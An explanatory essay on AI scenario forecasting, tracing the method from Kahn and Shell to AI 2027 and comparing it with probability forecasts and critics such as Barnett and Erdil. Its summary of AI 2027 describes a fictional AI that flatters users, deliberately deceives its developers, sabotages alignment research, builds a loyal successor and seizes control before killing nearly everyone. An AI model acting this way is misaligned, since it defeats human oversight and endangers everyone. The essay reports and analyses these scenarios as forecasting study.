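# Scenario forecasts of AI to 2035 and 2045: how far they can be trusted, and what can be forecast instead

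## What is a scenario forecast?

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its author presents as plausible or likely. The best-known ones about artificial intelligence (AI) start with the AI systems that exist when they are written, continue to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and then describe how governments and economies respond. Forecasters also make other kinds of claims about AI, and the form of a claim determines what would count as being wrong.

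The claim that AI will have taken over half the office jobs in the United States by the end of 2035 might be expanded into the following scenario forecast. In 2029, a laboratory sells a model that can manage a month-long project without supervision. Banks and insurers stop hiring junior staff in 2031, a recession in 2033 pushes slower firms to copy them, and by December 2035 AI has taken over half the country's office jobs.

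A probability forecast states the chance that a precisely defined event happens by a given date. For this scenario, it might be a 20 percent chance that US government statisticians count fewer than half as many office workers in December 2035 as in December 2025. This forecast leaves out the banks and the recession. It also leaves out the cause of the decline, because a headcount cannot separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to anything else.

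The same claim can also serve scenario planning, which means preparing for several contrasting futures without claiming that any one of them is likely. A labor ministry might compare the future of empty desks with one in which office employment holds steady while wages fall, and another in which AI progress stalls after a financial crash. Officials would then ask whether unemployment insurance would still work in each. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes current business practice similarly, as using a small set of contrasting, plausible futures without attempting prediction.

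These forms fail in different ways. A single 20 percent forecast can hardly fail, since one such event in five should happen, but a long series of them will show whether the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. The story can get the outcome right but the events leading to it wrong, or get 2029 and 2031 right and then miss. The ministry's set fails if none of its scenarios matches what happens, or if nobody at the ministry changes anything as a result.

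### From nuclear war to AI

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defense research organization, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. A profile in strategy+business traces scenario planning to these stories. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "in some detail a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. This detail forced analysts to deal with dynamics they could avoid when thinking abstractly, and it exposed the branching points where somebody's choice mattered. Kahn told critics who thought such stories dangerously remote from reality that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". He also warned planners against considering only the most probable course of events, because history tends to produce sequences that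 most observers would have found implausible.

Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. In the late 1960s its planners relied on a system that forecast six years ahead and in effect assumed that existing trends would continue. In 1967 two of them, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise at Kahn's Hudson Institute that covered the period to 2000. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of the Shell scenarios, the exercise produced essentially two worlds, a harmonious one with free trade and a tense one with protectionism and state direction.

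Wack (1985) later explained in *Scenarios* why Shell gave up on forecasts. He argued that they are right fairly often, because the world often does not change, but fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them. He separated uncertainties from what he called predetermined elements, which are events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, and whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone can foresee high water at Benares about a week later. Looking for similar elements in oil, Shell's planners found that Iran's ratio of reserves to production dropped rapidly in all their scenarios, and concluded that Iran would switch from pumping more oil to raising its price. Even so, Wack thought there were seldom enough predetermined elements to support a single-line forecast.

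The scenarios' benefit to Shell is less clear than the legend suggests, and much of the case for the method comes from people who practiced or sold it. In his article, Wack credits the scenarios with preparing managers for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* treats that story as partly myth-making by Wack and his followers. Drawing on the company's scenario archives, it argues that Shell also used scenarios to win over governments and to promote a future in which oil companies still led.

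Kahn and Wack both refused to attach probabilities to scenarios. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), they objected that numbers suggest a precision nobody has and draw attention to one "most likely" future when the unlikely ones may matter more. Millett disagreed, based on experience with more than 100 scenario projects, many of them at the Battelle research institute. Battelle's method took up to 24 factors, gave each two to four possible states by a target year, and assigned every state a starting probability. Experts then judged how much each state would raise or lower the probability of every other, and a program adjusted the probabilities and ranked the resulting combinations. Millett's practical argument is that executives never treat all scenarios equally. They tend to favor the ones that suit their company's culture and hopes, and they have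 to explain those preferences when the scenarios have probabilities.

Wack had also changed the meaning of "scenario". Kahn's scenario was a sequence of events, whereas Shell's was an alternative end state, regardless of the steps that led there. AI writers went back to sequences of events but dropped Kahn's disclaimer. The turning point was *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a post by a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026, aiming for the most realistic story he could manage. Four years later, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called the much longer story in *AI 2027* a "best guess" and named predictive accuracy as its goal.

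Kokotajlo's standard for a "best guess" in 2021 was that he knew of no similarly detailed story that seemed clearly more plausible to him. A story can meet that standard and still be very unlikely, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his story.

In a planner's set of scenarios, the spread between them shows the uncertainty. A single story has no such spread, so its author must state the uncertainty elsewhere, in a foreword or a separate table of probabilities, where many readers miss it. The advantage of a single story is that events can contradict it. Kokotajlo invited readers to compare his story with events, provided that anyone who held the errors against him produced a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. That is a fair way to rank the writers of such stories, but it doesn't settle whether even the best of them deserves a planner's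 trust.

### To predict, to explore, to recommend

People now use "scenario" for all of these things. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide for futures researchers, sorts them by the question the user wants answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The guide includes predictive work, though it notes that Kahn would have objected.

*AI 2027* is a scenario meant to predict. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), is meant to explore. CFG took nine yes-or-no questions about AI, considered all 512 combinations of answers, discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, is meant to recommend. In this scenario, which the nonprofit calls "a recommendation,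 not a prediction", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

These purposes overlap, so a scenario that is not meant as a forecast may still depend on one. CFG discarded every future in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can automate AI research, because it judged that governments would not care enough without that capability. That judgment is a prediction, although CFG says its exercise does not make predictions. *AI 2040* also depends on a forecast that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing. To judge how far to trust a scenario, a reader has to look for such forecasts as well as its stated purpose.

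### What the dates refer to

Most arguments over AI's future are about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. Here, AGI means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. This is close to the main definition in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND. Other definitions set different thresholds. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

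Such choices can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, even though the two questions sound nearly synonymous. Forecasting platforms use a narrower target because they need criteria that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this makes the platforms' dates too early for AGI in the broader sense.

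Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, regardless of how it performs on tests.

A timeline is a forecaster's estimate of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it. The two can vary separately, so two forecasters who both expect AGI in 2032 will describe very different versions of 2035 if one thinks takeoff will last six months and the other thinks it will last fifteen years. The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made in December 2026 has a horizon of nine years for the end of 2035 and nineteen years for the end of 2045.

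A timeline is best given as a distribution, a spread of probability over many years, and people then summarize it with a single year. They have at least two to choose from. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
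|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 14% | 14% |
| 2029 | 12% | 26% |
| 2030 | 10% | 36% |
| 2031 | 8% | 44% |
| 2032 | 7% | 51% |
| Later, or never | 49% | |

A single forecast can have a modal (most likely) year of 2028 and a median year of 2032, because the event cannot happen in the past but could happen much later than expected, which gives the distribution a long tail on one side. The year in the title *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year when they published, and their medians were later. When the group released new estimates, several newspapers compared the new medians with the old modal year, which makes any delay look longer than it was. The group's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, called the comparison wrong but acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. The estimates keep changing, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines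 Update* (2026) made them slightly shorter again.

Even an agreed definition and an agreed median leave one more ambiguity. Sarma and colleagues split the arrival of an AI capability into stages:

- **Capability:** a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Deployment:** firms and people have built it into widely used products and ways of working.
- **Societal transformation:** the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics become large enough to measure.

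AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may therefore both be right.

The gap between AI reaching a capability and that capability transforming the economy matters a good deal for forecasts of 2035. When American factories took up electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adopters. If AGI first existed in a laboratory in 2035 and AI followed the same course, a forecast of 2035 would be correct for capability, but the transformation would come between 2055 and 2075. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will be so slow, because software spreads almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a capable enough system might help with its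 own rollout. The ChatGPT figure is evidence about deployment, though, and people can try a product long before their employers reorganize around it, which is what took factories so long. A scenario that puts AGI and mass unemployment in the same year therefore also assumes a lag close to zero, and that assumption needs separate support.

Scenario forecasters argue that working through the future year by year, with specific dates and quantities, reveals things that abstract argument misses and leaves a record others can check. Critics argue that the further such a story runs, the more of it is invented. They think only some features of AI in 2035 or 2045 can be forecast concretely, such as the course of a measured trend or an outcome that many different paths share.

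## How is a long AI scenario written, and why?

The way authors write a long scenario determines how much of it they calculate and how much they make up. Daniel Kokotajlo and his four co-authors have been fairly open about how they wrote *AI 2027*, including the awkward parts. One of them, Eli Lifland, gives the fullest account in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, released in August 2026.

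### What happens in *AI 2027*

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but bungle many longer jobs. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, OpenBrain's AI helps it make progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 the AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. For the rest of the year, each generation of AI speeds up the research that produces the next, a loop researchers call an intelligence explosion. By December OpenBrain has superintelligence.

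The AI's behavior also worsens in stages. At first it flatters its users, because training rewarded answers that sounded good. Later it develops aims that its makers did not intend, and by late 2027 a version called Agent-4 is deceiving them on purpose. Staff find signs that it has sabotaged alignment research, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Someone quits and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down, with China only months behind.

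The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on. Agent-4 stays inside the company, where the computers and the influence are, and builds a successor loyal to itself. AI gradually takes over decisions in the company and then the government, robots spend 2028 and 2029 building more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI and barely manages to align it. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that even successful alignment would by default leave power with fewer than a hundred technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

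### Writing it, scrapping it, writing it again

Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked one period at a time, as he had in 2021, without aiming for a particular ending. They then discarded the result and started over. In a podcast interview, jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo estimated that the whole effort took about five people working full-time for more than half a year. His 2021 story had taken him roughly two months at half-time.

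When the draft reached what Kokotajlo calls the really crazy parts of 2027, the team paused to run tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which people act for governments, companies and the AI itself. A session lasts four hours and has 8 to 14 players. It begins in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. AI Futures Project starts there because, according to its *About Us* page, this is the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". It expects major governments to consider extreme moves after that.

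The story drew on about 25 of these exercises. The team considered using one game's events as the plot, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from the games. In one game, somebody proposed that advanced AI should design a lie detector that works on people. The American and Chinese leaders could then enforce a treaty by questioning each other's entire cabinets every day. The president also used it to test officials' loyalty. Many of them failed, and a coup and a countercoup followed. Kokotajlo says nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors until then.

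The biggest round of outside review came at the end of December 2024, when more than 100 people left comments. The reviewers the group thanks by name include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who is worried about AI's risks, and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of the current approach to AI. They read a draft but did not necessarily believe it. Expertise didn't help much on some subjects, such as American politics. The group asked congressional staffers and people at Washington think tanks how it would develop, and concluded that nobody knew. They had J.D. Vance win the 2028 presidential election because that was their best guess, though Kokotajlo is not confident that Vance will even run.

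The authors wrote the race ending first. They added the slowdown ending because they wanted to work out what success would look like, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem surer of disaster than they were. For a while they tried to write a slowdown that would still end well if alignment took much longer than two or three months. Lifland says they couldn't make one realistic, because it required too much of the world's governments. The published slowdown therefore depends on luck, since OpenBrain has only a few months to spare and its new methods happen to work.

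Finally, Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, and according to the foreword, the fun parts are his.

### Which numbers came first

Five research supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. For most of them, the authors did not build a model first and then write the story around its results.

In AI 2027, the compute forecasts depend least on the plot. Romeo Dean, the co-author who specializes in AI chips, handled them, and the team did much of the work early and then used the numbers in the story. The numbers were also easy to adjust later. For example, OpenBrain trains its first big model, Agent-1, with 4 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4 needed. An author who decided that 150 times was more realistic could change the figure without changing the plot.

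The authors also worked out the AI's goals in a supplement before writing them into the story, but they relied on judgment because nobody has data on what a superintelligence would want. They listed hypotheses and gave the AI the goals they thought most likely. In the story, it comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and resources, for their own sake. The security forecast was partly an input to the story and partly a check on it. According to Kokotajlo, it confirmed that China would probably manage to steal the weights, and changed little else.

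The takeoff forecast helped to set the time between four milestones: an AI that surpasses the best human coders, one that is also better at choosing and interpreting experiments, one that is far better at this work than any person, and superintelligence. For each gap, the authors estimated how many years people would need to cross it without AI's help, then divided that by how many times faster AI would make the research. Lifland gave an example using figures he recalled only vaguely. If people would need three years to get from the first milestone to the second, and AI made research five times as fast, the gap would take 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 years, or about seven months.

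The speed-up factors came from rough calculations and surveys, including questions such as how much better a company's best researcher is than its median one. The estimates of how many years people would need were even rougher, and Lifland calls them the method's biggest weakness. The calculation also assumed that the company got no additional chips during takeoff, which by itself makes the estimated takeoff too slow.

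The timelines supplement, by contrast, came after the story's date had been set. That date was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the project began. As Lifland recalls the reasoning, AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, companies had barely begun to train it on those, and no benchmark seemed likely to remain unbeaten after 2027.

The supplement makes a different argument. One version of it extends a trend in AI's task time horizon. This is the length of task an AI completes at a set success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published the trend in March 2025, weeks before the story came out. Lifland had to judge what horizon an AI would need to take over all of a company's coding, and how the trend would continue. He gave a 45 percent probability to steady exponential growth, 45 percent to growth in which each doubling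 takes less time than the last, and 10 percent to slower growth. He suspected that the doublings would get faster, but he saw little empirical support for this and other people disagreed, so he gave the first two possibilities equal weight.

The modeling did change what the authors believed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks their median forecasts for AGI. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 two months before *AI 2027* was published, mainly because of work that Lifland and a colleague were doing for the supplement. Lifland's moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 at publication, partly because the early models gave shorter timelines than he had expected.

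None of this changed the date in the story. Each event depends on earlier ones, so a one-year delay would have meant reworking a nearly finished draft. Alexander conceded that they kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". The medians have kept moving since, and Kokotajlo's reached December 2030 in January 2026. By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved his estimate for the automation of coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

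OpenBrain's lead stayed in the story for the same reason. When the authors began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would stay ahead. By the time they published, the race looked closer, but changing that assumption would have affected the whole plot. The assumption matters because, with several companies level, the AI the public sees would probably be closer to the best that exists, and more centers of power could check one another, though the companies might also race harder. Correcting a story takes much more work than revising a probability, so parts of it can be out of date on the day it appears.

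### How literally the authors meant it

Lifland describes the aim as a story that is as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the main points, such as misalignment and government involvement, the authors tried to choose what they thought most likely. The year was the single most likely one, but Alexander suggested reading the whole story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move more slowly in about four out of five futures. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a detailed response on the forum LessWrong, notes that almost nobody associated with the project expected things to go as fast as the story depicts.

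Choosing the most likely option at every step can produce an unlikely scenario, as Lifland explained with an example. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include such an event. But over the five years that *AI 2027* covers, the chance of getting through all 60 months without one is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 percent, if the months are independent. *AI 2027* tries to allow for this, but Lifland thinks it probably still includes too few strange events.

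They were much less sure of the details. Lifland recalls giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The alignment techniques that OpenBrain tries are only examples, and the authors weren't confident in any of them. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, as happens in the story, at less than 50 percent, since keeping people alive would take few of its resources. He says many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. Kokotajlo calls the probability of this exact scenario "extremely small".

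### Starting from two axes

Many planners construct scenarios differently. They choose the two forces that seem both most important and hardest to predict, and draw each as an axis with an extreme at either end. Each of the four resulting quadrants represents a future, and someone writes a story about how the world gets there. These writers know the ending before they start, whereas Kokotajlo's team had to work theirs out by writing.

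CFG, the European think tank, presents its scenarios on two axes like these. In CFG's *The future of AI*, one axis runs from gradual progress to fast progress driven by AI that automates research. The other runs from many competing developers to a single dominant one. There are five scenarios:

- **Plateau:** AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow jobs.
- **Big AI:** a few companies sell very capable agents and consolidate their control of the market.
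- **Diplomacy:** a major AI incident slows development down.
- **Arms Race:** the American and Chinese governments compete for supremacy.
- **Take-off:** AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence.

Each scenario has two endings. In one ending of Plateau, investors lose interest while ordinary people get cheap, helpful tools. In the other, hackers strip the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and cybercrime overwhelms small companies and town halls.

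The five scenarios came from the nine yes-or-no questions described earlier, which CFG had cut down from 25 by removing factors that were mostly causes or effects of the others. It removed job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. The two axes are a way of presenting the results, and they can't have produced five scenarios by themselves because they allow only four combinations. About 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, commented on the drafts. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to.

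CFG also wrote its stories first and then chose compute growth rates to match, the opposite order from *AI 2027*. The largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. These curves illustrate the stories but are not evidence for them.

Readers of a set like this don't see which scenarios the planners left out. CFG dropped the combination of powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse more relevant to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, although it did not think the combination unlikely. That is sensible for an exercise in preparing for trouble, but it means the share of scenarios that end badly is not an estimate of risk.

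CFG's scenarios also do not independently confirm *AI 2027* where the two agree, because Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's experts and CFG used the compute forecast from *AI 2027* as an upper bound for its own.

### What the authors hope to gain

Kokotajlo's first argument for the format is that it makes the writer think about things that never come up in a general discussion. While writing his 2021 story, he had to consider what chatbots would say when people asked about their feelings, and how companies would train them to answer. In an unpublished scenario he wrote at OpenAI, he realized that companies falling behind the leader would suddenly have a reason to call for safety regulation. His favorite example is the lie detectors.

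Someone might have had these good ideas without writing a story. A fair test would have some people write scenarios and others with similar knowledge spend as long on the same questions in another way, then compare what each group noticed. The existing evidence is mostly testimony from people who use the method. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, for instance, drew on facilitators' experience to study a similar AI role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. The abandoned slowdown ending is more persuasive evidence than the lie detectors, because the writers wanted a happy ending that didn't depend on luck and found that they couldn't write a coherent one. Writers also have to fix the problems they notice, however, and these writers noticed one with OpenBrain's lead but left it in.

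Another reason is that a concrete story gives critics something definite to dispute. AI 2027 has drawn specific objections, and some have led to corrections. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for any error and at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast. After titotal, a pseudonymous physicist, found mistakes in the timelines model, the group revised it and offered a $500 bounty. Its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the other criticisms. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* objects that in the plot Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be aligned, which makes safety and an American victory look like the same cause. Critics could not have raised this objection to a general warning that AI might be dangerous.

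The story has been less successful at prompting rival stories. The group offered $2,500 for a good alternative scenario and got about 15 entries, most of them poor by Kokotajlo's account. The story also makes fewer independently testable claims than its length suggests. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*, most of the bets that critics proposed depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. One exception is a bet with the researcher Jan Kulveit on whether *AI 2027* will prove as accurate as Kokotajlo's 2021 story, to be decided in April 2028. The group wins $800 if it does and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the group's side is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance above 11 percent.

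Another purpose of the scenario is to show which decisions matter. The tabletop exercises all start from the same position but end very differently. In some games governments leave everything to the leading company, in some the AI follows human intentions, and a few end in a third world war. This suggests that choices made after April 2027 could change the outcome, although the differences may also reflect who was playing and how the facilitators ruled.

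In the story, the outcome depends on the committee's vote, but only because the authors assumed that a few extra months would be just enough to align the AI. If alignment takes ten years, both votes lead to disaster, and if it is easy, both turn out fine. Lifland says he is "generally confused" about how likely alignment is to go well, and that the AI in the story is misaligned probably because that was the team's median view at the outset. The vote illustrates what the authors believe about alignment, and someone with different beliefs would put the turning point elsewhere.

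Finally, they wanted to reach people who would never finish an abstract argument. Lifland says the response was far larger than he expected, around the 90th percentile of what he had imagined, and he thinks many people are now entering AI safety because of the story. Showing that the format was responsible would require giving some readers the story and others the same claims as an essay, then comparing what each group remembered and believed some weeks later. Lifland's impression is that many readers correctly concluded that AI could advance very quickly, while some fixated on 2027 or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

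Critics also worry that such readers will act on the scenarios. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the critic titotal's complaint that people have based life decisions on "shoddy toy models". He answers that people have to base their decisions on something, and that a rough model whose reasoning is visible is better than a guess.

Kokotajlo is more concerned about reflexivity, the effect a published forecast has on the events it describes. AI companies could use *AI 2027* to raise money, or cite the Chinese rivals it depicts as a reason to cut corners on safety. He says this keeps him up at night a bit. He defends publishing it by arguing that the companies would find some other justification for what they already want to do, and that the public can't avoid a danger it hasn't been told about.

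## Why do some forecasters decline to write one?

Around the start of 2025, while Kokotajlo's team was still writing *AI 2027*, Matthew Barnett declined to write a scenario of his own. Barnett worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and was arguing on LessWrong about what society would look like after AGI. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024) had claimed that AI able to replace human labor would entrench people who were already powerful and weaken society's reasons to care about everyone else.

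Barnett thought this future was too static. He expected biological humans to end up like retirees in a world that kept changing around them. AIs would be full members of society and pursue their own goals. He argued that some people would deliberately create independent AIs, much as parents want their children to have their own aspirations. Other AIs would go on serving people who had died. Humans who wanted to keep up could upload their minds to computers and expand them.

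That picture is fairly specific, and another commenter asked Barnett what a detailed scenario from him would look like. He wasn't entirely opposed to writing one, but he doubted it was the best way to clarify their disagreement. He saw the future as "a cloud of uncertainty" that gets harder to map the further ahead he looks, so a long scenario might give "the false impression that I am confident in a specific model".

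The commenter replied that a scenario doesn't require predictable paths, and that writing one sometimes shows an author that their view assumes something implausible. Kokotajlo replied separately that uncertainty wasn't what divided them. He loved scenario forecasting, and he too saw a wide range of possibilities that became harder to map further into the future.

Barnett will estimate when an event happens and describe where the world might eventually end up, but he declined to supply the sequence of events in between. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for when annual GDP growth passes 5 percent as between 2035 and 2040, and another speaker's as between 2055 and 2060.

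### What they still disagree about

Part of the remaining dispute is about whether scenarios mislead readers. Barnett's worry about false impressions has some support, since Lifland noticed that some readers of *AI 2027* fixated on the year in its title. But this is a reason to label a scenario carefully or show it to fewer people. The commenter who asked for one already knew that Barnett was uncertain, so was unlikely to be misled.

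A deeper disagreement is about whether someone who believes AI is heading toward a certain outcome needs to describe a plausible path to it. Barnett thought AIs could quickly acquire a large share of the world's power without much violence. The commenter thought a quick handover would be hard without some kind of forcible takeover, because every peaceful version they tried to imagine stopped making sense. If Barnett had written one coherent story of a quick, peaceful handover, even one he thought had only a 1 percent chance of happening, the commenter would have had to accept that it was possible or say which step failed.

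A writer can offer an example like this without being confident that events will follow it. If there really are many routes to a peaceful handover, describing one shouldn't be very hard. If Barnett had tried and failed, he would have learned something, as Kokotajlo's team did from the slowdown ending it abandoned. This test is far from perfect, because a writer may fail for lack of imagination, and a skilled one can make an impossible step sound natural.

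Writing a scenario wouldn't settle some disagreements. The commenter conceded that this is true of the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up its own development without additional chips. An author can write a coherent scenario in which this happens or one in which it doesn't.

Another reason to decline is that a long scenario takes months to write. Others on LessWrong have complained that people ask critics for a whole scenario when they dispute only one part of someone else's. Settling a single point takes less work. Barnett could have covered the handover in a page or two, saying who gives up power, roughly when, and why they don't resist.

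### Plans that go out of date

Barnett worried that a story would misrepresent how much its author believes. His colleagues Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu doubt that anyone's detailed beliefs about AI's future are worth much. Both worked on forecasts at Epoch AI before they co-founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. They made this argument in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has invested in Mechanize.

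Besiroglu said that much of their disagreement with people like Kokotajlo comes down to the question "what is the power of reason?" He thinks people learn most of what matters about a new technology from experiments and from using it. He therefore considers it "somewhat futile" to look for good policies by war-gaming AI's future, and thinks many of the policies this produces might later look silly.

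Erdil argues that any detailed plan made today will be obsolete by the time the events arrive, because people will have learned so much and changed their minds on so many questions. Fast growth makes this worse, since ten years of accelerated change are harder to foresee than ten ordinary ones. Besiroglu borrowed a question from the economist Robin Hanson about what somebody in the 1500s could have done, knowing only what people knew then, to improve the world of today. Besiroglu thinks people now are in an even worse position to influence the distant future, because much more will change before technology matures.

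He also gave an example from AI. Building a model in 2015 that could reason through problems would have required tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of training data and ways to make the model run fast enough to be useful. Developers spent several years solving those problems, and reasoning looked easy only afterwards. Besiroglu expects the same of agency, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period. But such surprises can also shorten a timeline. Patel pointed out that once large language models existed, developers needed only a small fraction of the total computing power to add reasoning.

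Erdil would rather have better institutions and the flexibility to respond to new information than a detailed plan. This is sensible but hard to act on. When Patel asked what someone should do now if they feared a future full of suffering digital workers, Erdil suggested making today's AI systems value happiness and building the capacity to notice such a problem and intervene later. He admitted that this capacity was "a nebulous thing" and that he didn't know how to build it.

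A government would run into the same difficulty. The power to shut down a data center within an hour is valuable if AI makes its biggest advances inside one company over a few weeks. If automation spreads through the economy over twenty years, a good system for retraining workers and supporting their incomes would be more useful. Officials with a limited budget have to decide how much to spend on each, which requires some view of how events might unfold.

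### The bombing that Britain expected

Erdil's main historical example is the British government's attempt to forecast what air raids would do in the Second World War. Aircraft had dropped bombs in the First World War, but on a much smaller scale and with primitive equipment. By his account, officials expected hundreds of thousands of casualties within two or three weeks, and many people concluded that another war would be an unbearable disaster. Bombing caused fewer casualties in Britain over six years than officials had expected in those first weeks.

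Histories of the war broadly support him. They commonly cite a prewar estimate that bombing would kill 600,000 people in the first 60 days, or 10,000 a day. It actually killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war, an average of about 30 a day. Part of the gap arose because Germany didn't begin its sustained bombing of British cities until a year into the war.

Erdil attributes the error to "boring practical reasons". Defenders shot down too many bombers in daylight, and crews that flew at night missed most of their targets. Firefighters put out more of the fires than planners had expected. Erdil also says the Allies spent four or five dollars on aircraft, fuel and training for every dollar of capital they destroyed in Germany.

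Patel objected that the planners were right about how destructive bombers could be. American firebombs killed 84,000 people in Tokyo in a single night, and by the end of the war the Americans had trouble finding an undamaged city to drop an atomic bomb on. Erdil replied that such destruction took years, whereas the British had expected it within weeks. Both points are fair. Someone who predicted in 1938 that bombers would eventually burn down a city in a night was correct, but British leaders deciding whether to risk a war that year needed to know what bombers could do in 1939.

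The example is good evidence that people can misjudge a technology by a factor of a hundred or more before anyone has used it at scale, which is a fair worry about AI. It is weaker evidence for Erdil's general claim, because he picked one forecast that failed badly and somebody else could pick one that succeeded.

The failed forecast was also a numerical estimate, not a story, and more detail might have helped. An author describing the first raid hour by hour would have had to decide whether the bombers came by day or by night, and what the firefighters did. A story would not have revealed how badly crews would aim in the dark, but realistic night exercises might have. I think planners should test the assumptions that matter most, which is easier once somebody has written them down.

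### Cautious about stories, bold about AI

Erdil and Besiroglu still expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, and Erdil thinks the resulting gain in wealth will probably exceed all the gains since 1800. He told Patel that by around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. In an essay on why he expects AGI to take decades, Erdil gave full automation of remote work about a 30 percent chance by 2035.

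He disagrees with *AI 2027* mainly about how growth will take off. He gives only about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, AI software progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. He thinks AI research also needs experiments and real-world data, which simulated researchers in a data center can't produce by reasoning alone. He finds it quite plausible that explosive growth will come later, once AI has automated much of the economy and companies reinvest the proceeds in more chips, factories and AI.

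Erdil gets his date partly from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia. He estimated that the world's employers pay roughly $20 trillion a year for work that people could do remotely, and asked when Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue grew exponentially at a steady rate, but centuries if it stayed on the straight line he thought it had followed since early 2023. Because booming industries usually slow down, he chose a curve in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 percent with each doubling. Internet companies' revenue, for example, doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast. Nvidia hasn't slowed down yet. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year.

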